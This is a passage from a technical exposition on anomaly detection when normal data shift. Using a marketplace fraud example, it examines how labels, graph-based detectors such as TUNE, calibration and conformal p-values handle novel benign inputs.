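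Deep SAD starts from the weights of an autoencoder, which must preserve y to copy its input. But Deep SAD then minimises a loss with no reconstruction term, so nothing in that loss preserves the information the autoencoder kept. The loss also doesn't measure how much of that information survives, which depends on how long training runs and how strong the penalty is.

Discarding a feature can also prevent false alarms. With z = x, an honest seller at (0, 6) has the same representation as a typical phone seller and passes. A new type of fraud involving bursts of fake holiday orders would pass too. The drone seller at (4, 6) is still flagged because it shares with the frauds the one feature the encoder keeps, x.

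Another limitation of Deep SAD is its single centre, since a marketplace has several kinds of honest seller. A *multi-prototype* model of normality keeps K centres and scores an input by its squared distance from the nearest one, minₖ ‖φ(x) − cₖ‖². Suppose laptop sellers lie near (0, 0), phone sellers near (8, 0) and frauds near (4, 0), and the representation is just the two features. If there are equal numbers of laptop and phone sellers, their average is (4, 0), and a single centre there gives frauds a score of 0 and honest sellers 16. With a centre for each kind, honest sellers score 0 and frauds 16. But a drone seller at (4, 6) now scores 52, up from 36. More prototypes describe the known kinds of normal more tightly, but drone sellers can't have a prototype until some of them are in the training data.

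### How labels change what the detector flags

The choice of labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other anomalies. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained with and without labels, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal data. They define the *relative scoring bias* between two detectors as the difference in recall at that false positive rate.

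One experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small photographs of clothes. The normal class was tops, with 6,000 training images, and the labelled anomalies were 600 images of one other class. Deep SVDD trained on the tops alone, and Deep SAD trained on the tops and the labelled anomalies. Another experiment took the labelled anomalies equally from two classes. The table gives the share of images that scored above the threshold, averaged over repeated runs, for seven classes that were in none of the training sets.

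| Class in the test | Tops only | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of the seven (calculated here) | 35% | 44% | 50% | 66% |

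Labelling shirts taught the detector to flag pullovers and coats, which resemble shirts, but it then missed most of the boots that Deep SVDD had caught. Labelling sneakers helped with sandals, boots and bags and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues likewise found, in six models and three datasets, that the damage is greatest when the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. In radio traffic measurements, labels for a narrowband attack reduced Deep SAD's recall on one wideband attack from 99% to 38%. A likely reason is that the network must magnify small differences to separate two similar groups, which weakens other features. Ye and colleagues suggest only that similar anomalies change the scoring function more.

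These figures measure recall, because Ye and colleagues count every class except tops as an anomaly. None of their tests includes a new kind of normal data. But the networks were not trained on boots or pullovers, so their scores would be the same if the experimenters had called these classes harmless. Each percentage in the table would then be the false positive rate on a novel benign category. Labelling shirts would have raised the false positive rate on pullovers from 13% to 90% and reduced the rate on boots from 92% to 29%. Labelling both classes raised the average across the seven unseen classes from 35% to 66%, which is an improvement only if those classes are anomalies.

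The comparison with drone sellers is only approximate. Harmless newcomers usually share more with the known normal data than a boot shares with a top, and 600 labelled anomalies are far more than most users have. Still, it is a reason not to treat better detection of unseen anomalies as evidence of fewer false alarms. Ye and colleagues note that false positive rates could also be compared at fixed recall, but they did not report that comparison, and with their set-up it would have covered only tops anyway.

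### Evidence from 2026

Yao and colleagues varied the number of labels in their benchmark. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies and a larger area is better. On tabular data with 1% of the anomalies labelled, DevNet scored 0.555 and CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.521. Deep SAD scored 0.379, barely above the median of 0.365 for methods without labels. CatBoost led DevNet by 0.715 to 0.666 with 10% labelled, and by 0.883 to 0.722 with all of them labelled. The specialised methods had an advantage only when labels were very scarce.

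A better classifier may still fail to distinguish harmless newcomers from frauds. For example, a decision tree that splits the two-feature data at x = 2 gives every point to the right of the split the same score, so the drone seller at (5, 6) would score the same as the confirmed frauds instead of higher.

Yao and colleagues also tested detectors on types of anomaly that were missing from the labels. In one test, the labelled anomalies lay far from the normal data and the new ones close to it. DevNet and two similar methods performed best when all the test anomalies were of known types. As the share of new types grew, they fell behind both CatBoost-style classifiers and *tabular foundation models*, networks pretrained on many tables that take the labelled records as examples. On images of metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores in narrow areas around the known anomalies and near-zero scores to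 the new ones. GANomaly, a reconstruction-based method, found both types but raised many false alarms. All the unfamiliar inputs in these tests were anomalies, so the false alarms were on familiar kinds of normal data.

In their experiments with wrong labels, labelling normal records as anomalies generally reduced performance more than labelling anomalies as normal. If an investigator wrongly confirms a drone seller as a fraud, the detector is trained directly to give drone sellers high scores, whereas a fraud marked as honest only adds to the frauds already hidden in the unlabelled data.

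In *IMPACT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on time series with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 labelled anomalies, which are closer to the numbers users have. In their general setting, where the labels cover all types of anomaly in the data, more labels improved the method's AUROC on most of eight datasets but reduced it on two sets of server measurements. In the hard setting, where all the labels come from one type, more labels helped with heart and brain recordings but hurt with pen movements and spoken digits. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting but did not test that explanation separately. It is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found for single labelled classes.

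In the hard setting, a method can also be much worse at detecting new types of anomaly than labelled ones. On the brain recordings, where the anomalies are epileptic seizures, WSAD-DT had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the labelled type of seizure and 0.51 on the other types, which is close to chance. IMPACT's averages were 0.85 and 0.72. DevNet, which led the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, stayed close to 0.50 on all eight datasets even in the general setting. On the heart recordings its AUROC was exactly 0.50 in every run, the result a detector gets when it gives every input the same score. A method's rank with few labels evidently depends a great deal on the type of data and on how the experimenters train the method.

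IMPACT gets better at detecting new types of anomaly partly by making artificial ones. It picks the normal training samples that contribute least to the model's performance, assuming these lie near the edge of the normal data. It then shifts their representations in the direction that most increases the error on validation data, and trains a second output to score the results as anomalies. Without this step, the AUROC on the brain recordings fell from 0.76 to 0.61 in the hard setting. The method could also increase false alarms, because the model learns to score the area just outside the known normal data as abnormal, and mildly unfamiliar but harmless inputs may lie there too.

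Zhou and colleagues did not test this, since the normal data in their tests come from the same categories as in training. Their pen-movement dataset would suit such a test, because they treat fifteen of its characters as normal and the other five as anomalies. A researcher could leave one of the fifteen out of training and measure how often the detector flags it, which would give the false positive rate on a novel benign category. Repeating this with 1 to 20 labelled anomalies would show whether the labels that help the detector find new anomalies also make it flag the omitted character more often.

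## Graph detectors: how new benign nodes are misjudged and distort their neighbours

Pan and colleagues ran this kind of test on graphs by leaving one group of normal nodes out of training, then measuring how well several detectors worked on data that included it. The unseen nodes got high anomaly scores, as the earlier examples would suggest. Familiar nodes linked to them also scored higher, although nothing about those familiar nodes had changed. They built a correction called TUNE, which uses this rise in the neighbours' scores as its training signal.

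### How a graph network mixes features

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. On the marketplace, each seller could be a node, with an edge between any two sellers who share many buyers. The edges can reveal fraudulent sellers who look ordinary individually, such as a ring of accounts that all trade with the same few buyers.

A graph neural network computes a node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours. *DDGAD* (2026) writes this as

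zᵢ = f(xᵢ, {xⱼ : j ∈ N(i)})

where N(i) is the set of nodes linked to node i. In the simplest kind of network, each layer averages a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies an activation function. The next layer does the same with the output of the one before, so after two layers a representation depends on nodes two steps away. Without the activation functions, L layers reduce to Z = ÃᴸXW, where Ã holds the averaging weights and W is the product of the layers' learned weights. If some nodes' features change by ΔX, the representations change by ÃᴸΔXW. The change therefore reaches nodes up to L steps away.

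The detectors in the TUNE study train on nodes labelled normal or anomalous. Pan and colleagues tried their correction on GCN, a plain averaging network, and on BWGNN and GHRN, which were designed for anomalies that sit among normal neighbours.

### Semantic confusion

Pan and colleagues call novel benign nodes *unseen normals*, and they use *semantic confusion* to mean that the network places these nodes among the anomalies. They plotted BWGNN's representations for Tolokers, a graph of workers on a crowdsourcing platform. Without unseen normals, the seen normals and the anomalies formed separate groups. When unseen normals were included, they overlapped heavily with the anomalies. Pan and colleagues attribute this to training data with few anomalies and little variety in normal categories, from which the network learns too narrow a pattern of normality.

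The classifier made the same error with the drone seller at (5, 6), and this error would occur even in a graph with no edges. Edges can also be unfamiliar. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, give the example of a growing social circle. A new friendship is harmless, but it departs from the pattern of links in the training data, so the detector flags the edge.

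### Aggregation contamination

In the Tolokers plot, the seen normal nodes had moved too. Pan and colleagues call this *aggregation contamination*, in which unfamiliar neighbours enter the average and distort a familiar node's representation.

The classifier from the previous section, sigmoid(2x − 4), shows how. Its x, the return rate, is 0 for phone sellers, about 4 for confirmed frauds and 5 for drone sellers. Now suppose the detector first averages each seller's x with those of its four neighbours. (Suppose also that the frauds trade mostly with one another, so that averaging leaves them near 4 and the same classifier still fits.) The score of an unchanged phone seller then depends on who its neighbours are:

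| Drone sellers among the four neighbours | Average x | Phone seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 |

With four drone sellers around it, the phone seller scores as high as a confirmed fraud.

Averaging can also keep a new node from being flagged. A drone seller with four phone sellers as neighbours has an average x of 1 and scores 0.119, while one whose neighbours are other drone sellers scores 0.998. In this example, the first drone seller to join would probably not be flagged, and the alarms would start once drone sellers had links to one another.

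A second layer spreads the effect to nodes two links away. For example, a phone seller might have four neighbours who all sell phones, one of whom is linked to three drone sellers. After the first layer, that neighbour has an x of 3. After the second, the phone seller has an x of 0.6, and its score rises from 0.018 to 0.057.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing BWGNN's scores for seen normals before and after adding the unseen normals to the graph. They grouped the seen normals by the share of their direct neighbours that were unseen normals, which ranged from 0 to 60%. Average scores rose in every group and tended to rise more where the share was higher. Even the group with no unseen normals as direct neighbours scored higher, which Pan and colleagues put down to influence from further away in the graph.

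The comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, because adding nodes also adds edges. Many graph networks weight a neighbour by how many links it has, so adding even familiar nodes could shift the scores somewhat. Adding the same number of familiar normal nodes, linked in the same way, would show how much of the rise comes from unfamiliar features.

Some graph detectors already guard against misleading neighbours by learning to give certain neighbours less weight. Others, like BWGNN, use filters that depend less on neighbours being alike. Pan and colleagues argue that these defences don't help with unseen normal nodes, which appear only after training, so the network couldn't have learned to discount them. These nodes also have partly familiar features, which makes their influence harder to spot than an extreme anomaly's.

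Other methods address the mixing problem by looking for nodes of unknown classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, describes networks that estimate which nodes are unfamiliar and use the estimate to control how much each neighbour contributes, such as OODGAT, from *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (2023). Such a network could reduce how much the new drone sellers distort the phone sellers' scores, but it would still report the drone sellers, because it is designed to find nodes of unseen classes. The survey also covers methods that combine detection scores across linked nodes. On the marketplace, those could spread a drone seller's high score to the phone sellers linked to it.

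### How TUNE changes the features

TUNE leaves the trained detector as it is and changes the features that go into it, using no labels from the new data. A small network called the *aligner* computes a shift from each node's features and adds it to them:

X′ = X + MLP(X)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that doesn't use edges. Ideally, the aligner would move the drone sellers' features to where the phone sellers' are, and the detector would then give the drone sellers low scores. Pan and colleagues have no labels at this stage, so they can't train the aligner to reduce the detector's errors directly and instead train it to reduce the contamination.

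They do this by running the detector's encoder on X′ in two ways. The main branch mixes neighbours as usual and produces the representations H. The auxiliary branch replaces the averaging with an identity matrix, so that each node keeps only its own features. A linear map g, the *aggregation estimator*, then takes the auxiliary branch's output and predicts what the main branch would have produced in a neighbourhood free of newcomers. The prediction is H_dual = g(f_dual(X′)), where f_dual is the encoder without averaging. A large gap between H and H_dual suggests that unfamiliar neighbours have distorted the node, and the aligner's loss measures that gap:

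L_align = KL(H ‖ H_dual)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when p and q are the same, and about 0.08 when p is (0.7, 0.3) and q is (0.5, 0.5). Representations are not probability distributions, so they need to be normalised first, for instance with a softmax.

The estimator has to learn how a clean neighbourhood affects a node, but the graph it learns from already contains newcomers. TUNE therefore trains it to minimise the same divergence using only nodes whose anomaly scores are among the lowest in both branches. A low score in the auxiliary branch suggests that the node's own features are normal, and a low score in the main branch suggests that its neighbours have not disturbed it.

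The aligner needs a good estimator, and the estimator works on features that the aligner has changed. TUNE therefore updates them alternately, holding one fixed while it updates the other, until training converges. Computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

In the marketplace example, a phone seller with three drone sellers as neighbours has an average x of 3. An estimator trained on phone sellers whose neighbours also sell phones would predict 0 from this seller's own features. The aligner can identify drone sellers by their bursts of holiday sales, which phone sellers and confirmed frauds don't have. It can then remove the difference by subtracting 5 from every drone seller's x, which also lowers the drone sellers' own scores.

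### What the experiments found

Eight of the ten datasets label nodes only as normal or anomalous, with no categories of normal. Pan and colleagues therefore clustered the normal nodes by their features and withheld the smallest cluster from the training and validation data. They ran each experiment five times. The table gives the average AUROC in percent:

| Dataset | BWGNN | BWGNN with TUNE | GCN | GCN with TUNE |
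|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.4 | 92.2 | 21.2 | 55.1 |
| YelpChi | 51.9 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| Reddit | 59.6 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| Weibo | 93.0 | 95.3 | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| Tolokers | 62.0 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 66.3 |
| Questions | 50.4 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 60.6 |
| T-Finance | 92.4 | 94.3 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| T-Social | 80.1 | 82.7 | 69.8 | 81.9 |

With the correction, average AUROC rose on every dataset for both BWGNN and GHRN. BWGNN's gains ranged from 1.7 points on Reddit to 12.8 on Questions. But BWGNN had been close to chance on Questions and YelpChi, and it is still a weak detector on both.

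Adapting to new data is not enough to produce these gains. GTrans, an earlier method that also changes the features and edges of a test graph, lowered BWGNN's AUROC on all seven datasets where it fitted in memory. Pan and colleagues explain that such methods come from ordinary node classification and rely on assumptions that do not hold in anomaly detection, such as classes of similar size.

GCN on Amazon shows how unstable the correction can be. The network alone got 21.2, so far below chance that reversing its anomaly scores would have given 78.8. TUNE raised the average to 55.1, but the standard deviation rose from 1.0 to 22.8, so some runs probably ended well below chance.

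Some of the other spreads are suspiciously small, such as GCN's on Weibo, where the standard deviation fell from 14.1 before adaptation to 0.01 after it. Five separately trained networks would rarely end up that close together, so perhaps all five runs adapted the same one. If so, some of the gain on Weibo could come from which network they started with.

Pan and colleagues also tested TUNE with parts removed or replaced, using the three detectors on three datasets. Removing the estimator changed the AUROC by less than 2 points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, GCN on Questions, the AUROC fell from 60.6 to 43.0, which is worse than with no correction. They also replaced the alignment loss with one from an earlier anomaly detector that assumes linked normal nodes are similar. Results got worse in seven combinations, and in four the detector did worse than before any adaptation.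 The choice of loss seems to matter more than the estimator.

### From AUROC to false alarms

A higher AUROC doesn't prove that TUNE reduced false alarms on unseen normals. Pan and colleagues compute AUROC over all normal nodes, so it is the average of the AUROCs for seen and unseen normals, weighted by group size. For example, if unseen normals made up 10% of the normal nodes on Amazon, AUROCs of 87 for seen normals and 51 for unseen ones would give a total of 83.4. AUROCs of 97 and 49 would give 92.2, which matches the reported improvement even though unseen normals would rank slightly worse than before. The real figures may well be better, but the published totals can't rule this out. The paper refers to appendices for its precision–recall results and details of the data, but they are missing from the version posted in November 2025.

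The share of honest users that a detector with TUNE would flag is also unknown. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) reports that another graph detector, with its threshold set to allow 5% false positives, flagged up to 16% of legitimate nodes under five kinds of drift, about three times the intended share. The paper warns that new or sparsely connected accounts may lack the neighbours the method needs, and it recommends human review over automatic blocking. A similar figure for TUNE, split into seen and unseen normal nodes, would show whether the drone sellers stop triggering alarms.

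The withheld clusters may also be easier to correct than real new categories. A clustering algorithm groups similar nodes, so an aligner can easily move them back with much the same shift for each. Real drone sellers might be scattered, with some close to phone sellers and others close to frauds.

Pan and colleagues used real product categories for the other two datasets, Photo and Computers, which are graphs of products that customers buy together. They withheld the largest normal class and treated every class with fewer than 5% of the nodes as anomalous. TUNE improved all three detectors on both graphs. After adaptation, the anomalies also looked clearly separate in a t-SNE plot of BWGNN's representations, though t-SNE flattens high-dimensional data and can distort the distances between groups. The anomalies in these tests are harmless products from rare categories, and the unseen normal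 nodes come from a common one. The tests therefore show that TUNE works when newcomers greatly outnumber the anomalies. They don't show whether it works for a small group of newcomers, such as the first few drone sellers on a marketplace.

Benchmarks of this type can also exaggerate gains. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* when they re-ran three graph detectors with ten random seeds each. Researchers often report the test score from the training round that did best on the test set, a choice nobody can make in practice. For the detector Hossain and colleagues built, choosing the round this way rather than on validation data added about 8 AUROC points on Photo and on Computers. On three graphs with observed fraud, it added 1.1 points for Amazon, 0.2 for Yelp and 1.4 for T-Finance.

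These figures come from tests that did not include TUNE, so they give only a rough idea of how much the choice of round could matter. BWGNN's gains of almost 9 points on Amazon and YelpChi are much too large for the choice of round to explain, but it could explain the gain of 1.9 points on T-Finance and moderate gains on Photo or Computers.

They also tested the effect of training their detector on its own confident predictions, as TUNE's estimator does. Removing this step lowered performance by 3.8 to 6.5 points on the three small graphs where they had relabelled rare classes as anomalies. It made no significant difference on Amazon and slightly improved the results on Yelp and T-Finance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that confident predictions about a relabelled class are mostly correct because the class forms a coherent cluster, whereas real fraud may not. Pan and colleagues tested TUNE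 without its estimator only on Tolokers, Questions and Weibo, so it is still unknown whether the estimator helps on the fraud graphs.

### Anomalies move too

The aligner changes every node's features, including those of anomalies. A phone seller with one confirmed fraud among its four neighbours has an average x of 0.8, but the estimator predicts 0. Subtracting 4 from the fraud's x closes that gap, just as moving the drone sellers closes theirs. The alignment loss does not distinguish the two cases. In practice, frauds may be protected because they are fewer and so add less to the loss.

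In principle, the aligner could even give every node the same features. In a network that takes plain averages, each branch would then produce a single representation for all nodes, and an estimator with a constant term could match one to the other exactly. The loss would be zero, but the detector would be useless, like a collapsed Deep SVDD. The AUROCs show this did not happen in the experiments, presumably because the aligner makes only limited changes before training stops.

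New kinds of fraud are the greater worry. The aligner computes its shift from a node's features alone, so a fraudster who copies the drone sellers' features gets the same shift. Pan and colleagues withheld a group of normal nodes from training but did not withhold any type of anomaly, so their results do not measure how often TUNE would hide a kind of fraud that was absent from the training data.

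One way to limit this risk is to keep suspicious nodes out of the adaptation. *RINSE* (Fuad, Jahin and Hussain, 2026) does this for detectors that train on some graphs and score others. It keeps the trained detector fixed and tries to reconstruct each node of the new graph from a bank of normal patterns. It then adds the nodes with the lowest reconstruction errors to the bank, scores all nodes again and repeats. Across eight graphs, its average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.392, compared with 0.362 for the best earlier method.

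Fuad and colleagues report that 97 to 99% of the nodes they admitted to the bank were normal, but anomalies are rare in such graphs, so even a random selection would be mostly normal. If the bank reconstructs newcomers such as drone sellers as badly as it reconstructs frauds, their rule excludes both, and the drone sellers keep their high scores. They cite TUNE but do not compare the two methods. A comparison would have shown how serious this problem is.

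Excluding every anomaly from a detector's updates might still not be enough to improve detection. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) used the true labels to adapt time-series detectors on normal data alone, and detection clearly improved in only 90 of 180 cases.

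## What confidence means for an anomaly score

TUNE and RINSE both treat the nodes with the lowest anomaly scores as normal, and a marketplace that freezes the highest-scoring accounts treats them as fraudulent. Both uses assume that an extreme score reflects strong evidence. For example, the two-feature classifier gave the honest drone seller an overconfident score of 0.998, which looks like a 99.8% chance of fraud.

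People give an anomaly score one of three meanings:

| Meaning | What it would tell the marketplace | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | This seller is more abnormal than that one | The scores alone |
| Share of normal data at least as extreme | 2% of honest sellers score this high or higher | Scores of honest sellers |
| Probability of an anomaly | This seller has an 80% chance of being a fraud | Labelled frauds and honest sellers, in the proportions met in use |

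Raw network outputs can usually be trusted only to rank inputs. Suppose the marketplace replaces its classifier, sigmoid(2x − 4), with sigmoid(4x − 8). Both rank sellers the same way and reach 0.5 at x = 2, so the AUROC and the alarms at that threshold stay the same. But a seller at x = 2.5 scores 0.73 with the first and 0.88 with the second, and these can't both be the probability of fraud. The share of honest sellers who score at least as high is the same for both, but the marketplace can find it only by scoring honest sellers. Outputs are even less informative far from the training data, because a deep ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away in almost any direction.

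The second meaning matters whenever someone picks a threshold because the number itself looks high enough. DEMO, a graph detector, uses a fixed output threshold of 0.95 to decide which unlabelled nodes to treat as anomalies during training. Hossain and colleagues point out that the share of normal nodes scoring above 0.95 depends on the graph. Their own detector recomputes the threshold in every training round from the scores of normal nodes set aside for validation. Using a fixed 0.95 instead lowered its AUROC by 0.037 on the Computers graph but changed it by 0.005 or less on five others.

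For the third meaning, engineers calibrate classifiers so that about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, as Han and colleagues put it in a talk. Checking this requires labelled examples of both classes, which one-class detectors lack. A classifier that passes the check on laptop and phone sellers can still fail on drone sellers, because the check averages over the sellers in the test. For example, 1,000 drone sellers could each get a fraud score of 0.998 even though all of them are honest.

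### A calibrator that needs no anomalies

OWAD, which Han and colleagues built to handle normality shift, is designed to express confidence in the second sense, so it needs only normal data. Its calibrator replaces each output with the false positive rate that would result from using that output as the threshold.

Their example uses a detector whose output is its confidence that a record is normal, so low outputs trigger alarms. Five normal records have these outputs:

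| Raw output | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the threshold at 0.95, three of the five records (those at 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95) trigger alarms, a share of 0.6. All five raw outputs seem to show that the record is almost certainly normal, yet the one at 0.92 is the most abnormal of the group. For reconstruction errors, where high values are abnormal, Han and colleagues instead use the share of normal records with smaller errors. A calibrated value of 0.98 then means that 98% of normal records have smaller errors.

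They use isotonic regression to calibrate outputs between these points. It fits values to the targets with the least squared error, on the condition that the values never fall as the raw output rises. For instance, if the target drops from 0.4 to 0.3 as the raw output rises, both values become 0.35. False positive rates computed from distinct outputs are already in order, so the fit passes through every point, and linear interpolation gives an output of 0.97 a value of about 0.87. The regression matters mainly when many records share the same output, as is common in logs.

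The calibrator cannot interpolate outside the range of its data. A later sample in the same example includes outputs of 0.91 and 0.90, which are lower than any in the first sample. Han and colleagues set such outputs to 0, the most abnormal value possible, so a novel benign input can get the same value as the worst attack. Because both outputs become 0, their order is also lost, although preserving order was one of the calibrator's design requirements. This happens in the range where unfamiliar inputs and attacks tend to lie.

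### Testing for a shift

Calibration also makes it easier to test whether normal data have changed. OWAD compares an older sample, which people have already checked, with a new one:

1. It calibrates the outputs of both samples and sorts each sample into a histogram, with five bins by default.
2. It computes the KL divergence between the two histograms.
3. It pools the samples, shuffles them, splits them into two groups again and recomputes the divergence, 1,000 times.
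4. It counts the shuffles in which the divergence was at least as large as the real one, adds 1, and divides by 1,001.

The result is a p-value, and OWAD reports a shift when it is below 0.05. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal bins, all the raw outputs in the example fall into the top bin before and after the change, so the divergence is zero. About 20% of the older sample's calibrated outputs fall into each bin. If the new sample had 40% in the most abnormal bin, 30% in the most normal one and 10% in each of the others, the divergence would be 0.20.

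Han and colleagues tried the test on the Kyoto network traffic and on logs from a BlueGene/L supercomputer. They compared two successive periods, which they counted as shifted, and then one period with a random subset of itself:

| Data | Successive periods, raw | Successive periods, calibrated | Same period, raw | Same period, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | p = 0.13 | p = 0.00 | p = 0.21 | p = 0.49 |
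| System logs | p = 0.06 | p = 0.00 | p = 0.23 | p = 0.93 |

The calibrated outputs detected both shifts, which the raw outputs had missed. (With 1,000 shuffles, p cannot be lower than about 0.001, so 0.00 is rounded.) Simpler calibrators, such as straight lines drawn between the points, also detected the shift in traffic but missed the one in the logs. Han and colleagues attribute that miss to the many identical or similar values in the logs.

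Each dataset provides one comparison, and the raw outputs only narrowly missed the shift in the logs. The public datasets don't record when normality shifted, so Han and colleagues had to assume that successive periods differ. When nothing has changed, a sound test gives every value of p equally often, so 0.93 is no better than 0.49, even though Han and colleagues want p to be close to 1.

The test can miss a small group of unfamiliar sellers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new sellers deal in drones and all 100 fall in the most abnormal of the five bins, while the rest are spread evenly across all five. The divergence would be about 0.0002, which is less than the average of about 0.0004 between two random samples of 10,000 from identical data. But those 100 sellers would double the false alarms of a detector set to flag 1% of familiar sellers.

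A positive result doesn't prove that normal data have changed, because the new sample may contain anomalies, and a wave of attacks also shifts the histogram. OWAD therefore has people label some of the new records.

### Conformal p-values

*Conformal anomaly detection* also computes the share of normal data at least as extreme, but with a guarantee. The marketplace sets aside n honest sellers whom it did not use for training, scores them with the finished detector, and gives each new seller

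p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new seller is honest and comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With 999 references, the chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000, which is exactly what the formula gives. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that, in general, flagging every seller with p ≤ α produces false alarms on at most a share α of such honest sellers. This holds for any detector, though a bad one will catch few frauds.

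The references must be separate from the training data because a detector fits its training data more closely than fresh data. OWAD's first older sample is the training set, so its calibrated values are probably too extreme for new records of familiar kinds. Overfitting could then trigger OWAD's shift test. This does not affect the results in the table, because they compare two later periods.

The guarantee is also only an average over possible sets of references. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is too weak for someone who has just one set. If many marketplaces each drew 999 references and flagged p ≤ 0.01, their average false positive rate would be 1%, but about nine in ten would have a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of marketplaces, such as 90%. It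 raises the p-values, so the detector misses more anomalies.

Neither version helps distinguish drone sellers from frauds. If a drone seller and a fraud both score higher than all 999 references, both get p = 0.001, and adding references lowers both values together. The p-value measures evidence only against the hypothesis that the new input comes from the same distribution as the references. For a drone seller this hypothesis is false, so a low p-value is correct, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

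The difference becomes serious when software controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags everything up to that point. Suppose the marketplace screens 10,000 sellers with α = 0.1. Sixty frauds score above all the references, and about ten familiar honest sellers do so by chance. These 70 sellers have p = 0.001, but the procedure needs at least 100 at that level, so it flags nobody.

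Now suppose 100 of the 10,000 are drone sellers who also get 0.001. The procedure then flags all 170, of whom 110, or 65%, are honest. It still meets its guarantee, because Bates and colleagues count only inputs from the reference distribution as false discoveries, and only ten of the 170, or 6%, come from it. The drone sellers count as correct detections, and their presence is also the reason the procedure now flags the frauds.

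### When the references no longer match

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the references and the new input does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Normality shift breaks exchangeability because it makes the new input more likely than the references to have certain features, and the new input's score no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank.

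Weights can repair this if the shift changes only how common each familiar kind of input is. Each record gets the weight w, the ratio of its probability in use to its probability among the references. The p-value becomes

p = (w + total weight of references scoring at least as high) / (w + total weight of all references)

where w on its own is the new input's weight. If 900 of 1,000 references sell laptops and 100 sell phones, but new sellers are split evenly, each laptop seller gets a weight of 0.56 and each phone seller 5. The correction has a cost, because a few records now carry much of the weight. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 references are worth only 360.

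For drone sellers, the ratio's denominator is zero. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that weighting cannot correct for regions the references do not cover. In their demonstration, weighting restored control of the false discovery rate, but they had created the shift by resampling normal records, so the shift included no new kind of normal data.

In practice, software estimates the weights with a classifier that tries to tell new records from references, so a drone seller gets a large but finite weight. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) describes how this limits p. However high the score, p cannot fall below the new record's weight, w, divided by the total weight, which includes w. If the 999 references have a total weight of 999 and the drone seller has a weight of 111, the minimum is 111/1,110 = 0.1. At any threshold below 10%, a method that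 previously flagged every unfamiliar seller would therefore flag neither the drone seller nor a new type of fraud with the same weight.

The standard remedy multiplies w in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. A seller who scores above all the references then gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.1, so a marketplace that flags p ≤ 0.01 would flag one in ten such sellers, whether or not they are honest. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose replacing each reference score with a small bell curve and measuring the weighted area above the new score. They report more detections than either older method, but their guarantee holds only for large samples. They also cap extreme weights.

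Smoothing the reference scores with bell curves makes p-values very small again for unfamiliar inputs. A score that exceeds the highest reference score by five times the curves' width (the bandwidth) gets a p-value below 3 in 10 million. No reference score is anywhere near it, so that number comes from the shape of the curves and is overconfident too.

Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe a test that detects when p-values in a stream stop being valid. It works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. Each new p-value multiplies the stake by εp^(ε−1), for a chosen ε between 0 and 1. As long as each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the stake by 15.8 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If one seller in ten deals in drones and gets a p-value of 0.001, the stake typically passes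 100 after about 45 sellers. If only one in a hundred sellers does, the stake tends to shrink, and the test will probably miss the change. In their demonstration the change was a growing share of anomalies, so this test, too, responds to attacks as well as to new normal data.

### Declining to decide

A detector can also abstain and leave the decision to a person. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) distinguishes *novelty rejection*, where a model abstains because an input is unlike its training data, from *ambiguity rejection*, where it abstains because the input is too close to the decision boundary. The paper develops a form of ambiguity rejection that works without labels. The method measures how stable the detector's decision is and abstains when stability is low, which happens for only a limited number of inputs.

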